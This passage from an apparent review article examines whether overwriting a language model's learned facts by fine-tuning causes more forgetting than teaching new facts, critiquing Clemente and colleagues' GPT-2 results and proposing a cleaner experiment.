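Clemente and colleagues' summary of this as a fall to below 60 percent even after 10 to 100 contradictory facts is too sweeping for the smallest batch. Training 20,000 random neurons, for instance, taught the model 94 percent of the ten facts and preserved 69 percent of the tracked ones. But most of the methods that preserved more did so because they taught the model little. MEMIT taught it none of the ten facts. Other studies found that MEMIT worked well in larger models, so its settings here probably didn't suit GPT-2 small or facts that the model had only just learned by fine-tuning.

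With 1,000 facts, plastic neurons learned little and still lost most of the tracked knowledge. GPT-2 XL behaved similarly, losing many tracked facts even in runs where it failed to learn the contradictory ones. The model had replaced few answers in these runs, so the damage more likely came from trying to replace them than from succeeding. As long as the model gets a contradictory fact wrong, its training loss stays high and training keeps changing the weights.

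### What else differed between the conditions

Clemente and colleagues conclude that contradictory updates are inherently destructive, and that this may be a fundamental limit of neural networks. But their two conditions also differ in several other ways, some of which could account for part of the gap.

The most obvious difference is the third round of training, which only the overwriting condition had. Clemente's thesis partly corrects for this by counting a tracked fact only if the model still retained it after the second round, so losses from that round don't appear in the table. The second round could still have weakened the remaining facts, making them easier to lose in the third.

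The overwriting round also took 20 passes through the data instead of 10, because the model needed that many to learn the contradictory facts. The extra passes are probably not the main reason it lost more of the tracked facts. When Clemente and colleagues used LoRA with identical settings for both kinds of change, the models learned fewer of the contradictory facts and still lost far more of the tracked ones.

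The amount of training also can't explain the result for the smallest set of contradictions. The thesis gives a batch size of 32, so ten facts fit in one batch and 20 passes means only 20 weight updates, compared with about 320 for teaching 1,000 new facts. Yet after those 20 updates, the fully fine-tuned model kept 11 percent of its tracked facts, less than it kept after 100 or 1,000 contradictions. If contradiction alone caused the loss, more contradictions should have caused a greater loss.

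Repeating the same ten sentences in training could be harmful whatever they contain. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on a single CounterFact edit, its writing became highly repetitive, even though most such edits didn't displace a true answer. The first version of the paper by Clemente and colleagues includes no run with only 10 or 100 new facts, so its results don't separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of a tiny training set.

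The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is also a problem. The thesis used 0.001 for GPT-2 small in all three rounds and reports that new facts left 60 percent of the tracked knowledge intact after full fine-tuning. The later paper reports 93 percent and gives a learning rate of 0.0005 for the same model, which could explain the better result. But its figures for contradictory facts with full fine-tuning match those in the thesis to three decimal places, so it may be comparing new facts taught at the lower rate with contradictory facts taught at the higher one. In the thesis, where the rate is the same, 60 percent of the tracked knowledge survived 1,000 new facts and 18 percent survived 1,000 contradictory ones. The gap is still large, but teaching new facts no longer looks harmless.

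Finally, the contradictory facts were false and the new ones were true. This matters because all the facts come from CounterFact, where thousands of records share a few hundred answers. Training on another 1,000 true statements reinforces patterns that also support the tracked facts, such as French-sounding names going with French as a mother tongue, while training on 1,000 false statements weakens those patterns. When trained on false statements, the model could even reduce its loss by learning to avoid the expected answer in general, which would ruin its score on the tracked facts. The "unrelated" facts have different subjects from the contradictory ones, but many share their relations and answers.

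An experiment could test this by reversing the order, teaching the false versions in the second round and correcting them in the third. The corrections would contradict what the model had learned just as strongly as the false versions did originally, but they would agree with the tracked facts. If the damage were much smaller, falsehood would explain more of the original result than contradiction would.

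### Why separate neurons did not help

Surprisingly, contradictory facts did this much damage through neurons the network had hardly used. Two experiments in Clemente's thesis help explain why, although both involved only new facts.

In one experiment, Clemente set aside up to 20,000 neurons, froze them while the model learned the 2,000 tracked facts, and then taught the new facts using only those neurons. The model still lost some tracked facts, and more than when Clemente chose the plastic neurons after the tracked facts had been learned. Part of the reason may be that the reserved neurons were especially good at learning facts, so the model had to learn the tracked facts with less suitable ones. But the result also shows that teaching new facts can damage old ones even when no neuron is trained on both. Each neuron's output feeds into later layers, so changing a neuron alters the signals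 that reach the rest of the network.

In the other experiment, Clemente and colleagues identified the neurons that were most active while a model learned 10,000 facts, then went back to the original model and trained only those neurons on different facts. Training 8,000 of them gave close to 100 percent accuracy on the different facts, compared with about 40 percent for 8,000 little-used neurons. They relate this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a smaller one that can learn a task nearly as well. The result means that the neurons best able to learn a fact tend to be the ones that other facts depend on.

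### Recognizing a contradiction before training

If contradictory facts are more dangerous, it would help to recognize them before training. Clemente and colleagues built a classifier that sorts statements into familiar, novel and contradictory. They ran each statement through GPT-2 small and computed the gradients without changing any weights. They then took the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles of each layer's activity and gradients, and trained a standard classifier on these statistics.

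The classifier was right 94.7 percent of the time for the pre-trained model and 99.5 percent for a model fine-tuned on the familiar facts. Guessing would score 33 percent. A version that used only the model's output probabilities reached 98.3 percent on the pre-trained model, so the method works without access to the network's internal states.

These scores are probably too optimistic for real use, because only the novel statements had invented subjects. Some of them were quite strange, such as one about reaching the "Floating Academia of Zephyria" through the "Cloud Realms". A classifier could recognize this group by its odd vocabulary without any sign that the model lacked the fact. Odd names can't explain the whole result, however. Even if they gave away every novel statement, the classifier for the pre-trained model must have sorted about 92 percent of the others correctly, since

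(3 × 0.947 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.92.

The remaining task, telling familiar statements from contradictory ones, is fairly easy. The familiar facts for the pre-trained model were ones it had already completed correctly, so it would usually give their answers a high probability and the false answers a low one. A true statement about a real but obscure person is much harder to classify, because the model may also give it a low probability. Mistaking it for a contradiction would keep useful knowledge out of the model. The tests include no statements of this kind. For a single planned edit, it is simpler to ask the model the question beforehand.

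Clemente and colleagues suggest that a developer who finds a contradiction should keep the old fact and add context instead of overwriting it. For example, the statement that Messi has played for Inter Miami since 2023 is compatible with his earlier years at Paris Saint-Germain. In principle, this would turn an overwrite into something closer to an injection. But the model would still have to change its answer to "Which team does Messi play for?", and Clemente and colleagues did not test whether dated statements cause less damage.

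### A smaller gap in longer texts

Rosati and colleagues compared overwriting with teaching without an extra round of training. They sorted their edits by whether the model already contained the original statement before the edit, then compared the articles the edited models generated in each group.

Rosati and colleagues found that injection was generally easier than replacing true answers, which agrees with the extra training that Clemente and colleagues needed. But the articles written after injections were less consistent with other true facts connected to the edit than those written after replacements.

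The injections may not be to blame for this. A model that can't name the city where a building stands probably doesn't know its architect either, so its article about that building would contain mistakes even without an edit. A fair test compares the edited model's article with what the unedited model writes about the same subject. Sorting edits by what a model already knows also tends to separate famous subjects from obscure ones, and fame itself can affect the results. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, for example, ROME had much more trouble updating facts that followed from an edit when the subject was popular.

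The differences in the article ratings were small, but the group of true replacements on GPT-J had only about eight CounterFact edits. The other group mixed real gaps in knowledge with firmly held mistakes, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. The study is weak evidence that the difference is generally small, but it shows no sign of the collapse that Clemente and colleagues saw. Each edit was made alone, mostly with methods that limit the change to the weights or leave them untouched.

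### Comparisons on newer models

Zheng and colleagues overwrote existing facts in Llama 3.1 and taught it new ones, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers for both. Teaching the model about invented future events lowered its score by 6 points on a test of factual questions and by 4 on exam questions, whereas counterfactual edits lowered its score by 44 points on questions whose answers should not have changed.

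This resembles the pattern from GPT-2, in a model with about 70 times as many weights, but does not clearly confirm it because the tests were different. The questions used after the counterfactual edits came from the same benchmark as the edits and had a similar form, while the tests used after the new facts covered general knowledge unrelated to the invented events. Damage usually shows up more in tests closely related to the change. The training pairs also differed, because those for the new facts included many questions that the model should decline to answer.

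Adding true answers to other questions prevented nearly all of the loss from the counterfactual edits, so most of that loss came from training on edits alone, not from replacing answers as such. Clemente and colleagues never included tracked facts, or others like them, in the overwriting round. Doing so might have prevented much of the collapse, although the result for Llama 3.1 doesn't prove that it would work in GPT-2.

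Other studies show that injection can be destructive too. When a version of Google's PaLM 2 was trained only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before was 56 percent, compared with 96 percent when training stopped early. This 40-point gap is about as large as the loss from new facts in Clemente's thesis. However, Kaplan and colleagues found almost no forgetting with random identifiers, so a comparison that uses them for new facts but real names for overwrites would exaggerate the difference between injection and overwriting.

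Conversely, overwriting many facts doesn't always ruin a network. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3's locality score was 21 points lower. Full fine-tuning caused a much larger loss in GPT-2 small with half as many edits. The comparison is loose, because Llama 3 probably didn't hold the true answer in many cases, and the score only compares two answers.

The best-supported finding is that an answer is harder to replace when the model is more confident in it. This appears in GPT-2 with fine-tuning and in Llama 2 and GPT-J with editing methods, as the arithmetic of probabilities would suggest. The damage to the model can depend as much on the training data, learning rate and method as on whether the change overwrites knowledge or adds it. Clemente and colleagues have good evidence that overwriting by plain fine-tuning on false statements is especially harmful in small models, but they don't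 show that contradicting what a model has learned is always this harmful.

### An experiment that changes only the prior answer

A cleaner comparison would give two copies of a network the same final training and vary only what they had been taught beforehand. The subjects should be invented, so that neither copy could have learned the answers in pre-training, and their names should resemble real ones.

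| Round | Network that overwrites | Network that learns something new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 facts to track | The same 2,000 facts |
| 2 | 1,000 facts about group A, with one set of answers | 1,000 facts about group B |
| 3 | 1,000 facts about group A, with different answers | The same facts about group A as the other network |

If "Sylvan Myrthil" belongs to group A, the first network might learn in round two that his mother tongue is French and in round three that it is Spanish. The second network would learn about other people in round two and first learn about Myrthil in round three. Both networks would then have had the same number of rounds and the same sentences in the last round, and neither French nor Spanish would be the truer answer.

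The experimenter should repeat the last round with 10, 100 and 1,000 facts, with and without other known facts mixed in. To test whether the distance between the old and new answers matters, the experimenter could make the round-two answers close to the final ones or far from them. If the final answer is Spanish, for example, Portuguese would be close and Japanese would be far. The tracked facts should include some that share a relation or an answer with group A and some that share neither, because the calculation with Paris and Rome predicts that overwriting will do most of its additional damage to facts that share one or the other.
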